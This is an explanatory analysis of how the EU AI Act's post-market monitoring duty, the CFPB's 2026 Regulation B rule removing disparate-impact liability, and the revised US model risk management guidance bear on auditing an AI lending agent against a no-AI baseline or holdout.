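The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that built it, to monitor the system once it is in use. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, providers collect and review experience from the system's use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. A provider could do all of this with complaints and error rates, and never estimate what would have happened without the system.

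*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The monitoring duty covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect before those dates. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. It could ask for a baseline in the template, but the amended article does not require it to.

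A system already in service when the rules take effect is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office some of the powers an auditor needs. The office can order access to a system, make a company keep data, and appoint independent auditors. But these powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. They apply to a deployer only if it is also the provider or part of the same company, so they don't cover a lender that uses an agent built by someone else. The regulation also doesn't mention ordering a holdout. It does make one kind of audit easier by allowing deployers to process sensitive personal data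 where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Until this year, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. The CFPB's new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July. According to the bureau's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, it removes the "effects test" and states that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact.

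The old approach compared how a lender's policy affected different groups, and could lead to asking whether another policy would serve the lender as well with a smaller gap. Even that approach didn't call for a comparison with no AI. The change weakens a federal reason to make even the comparison between groups. But Greenberg Traurig warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not accept the bureau's reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. States can also set their own rules. New Jersey has a disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are trying to overturn, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New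 Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

Regulation B doesn't prohibit a lottery that gives every applicant the same odds, because it treats nobody differently by race or sex. A lender that has refused most applicants from one ethnic group may want an exploration sample large enough to learn how they repay, but raising that group's odds would mean using ethnicity in a credit decision, which the regulation prohibits. The new rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define special purpose credit programmes, which extend credit to groups that lack it, so the lender can't use one to favour that group. The lender can instead draw a larger sample from everyone it refused.

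The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. For a credit model, this means checking predicted defaults against actual ones. That measures accuracy but doesn't show what loan officers would have done without the model. The guidance also defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so harm to a refused applicant counts only indirectly, for example if it leads to a lawsuit.

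The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose their own controls for them. The lender's agent would therefore fall outside the guidance even if the lender were a large bank. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that regulators withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

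The guidance's recommendation of "effective challenge" could still help an auditor. It means review by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. The guidance does not prevent a bank from giving those experts the authority to order a holdout.
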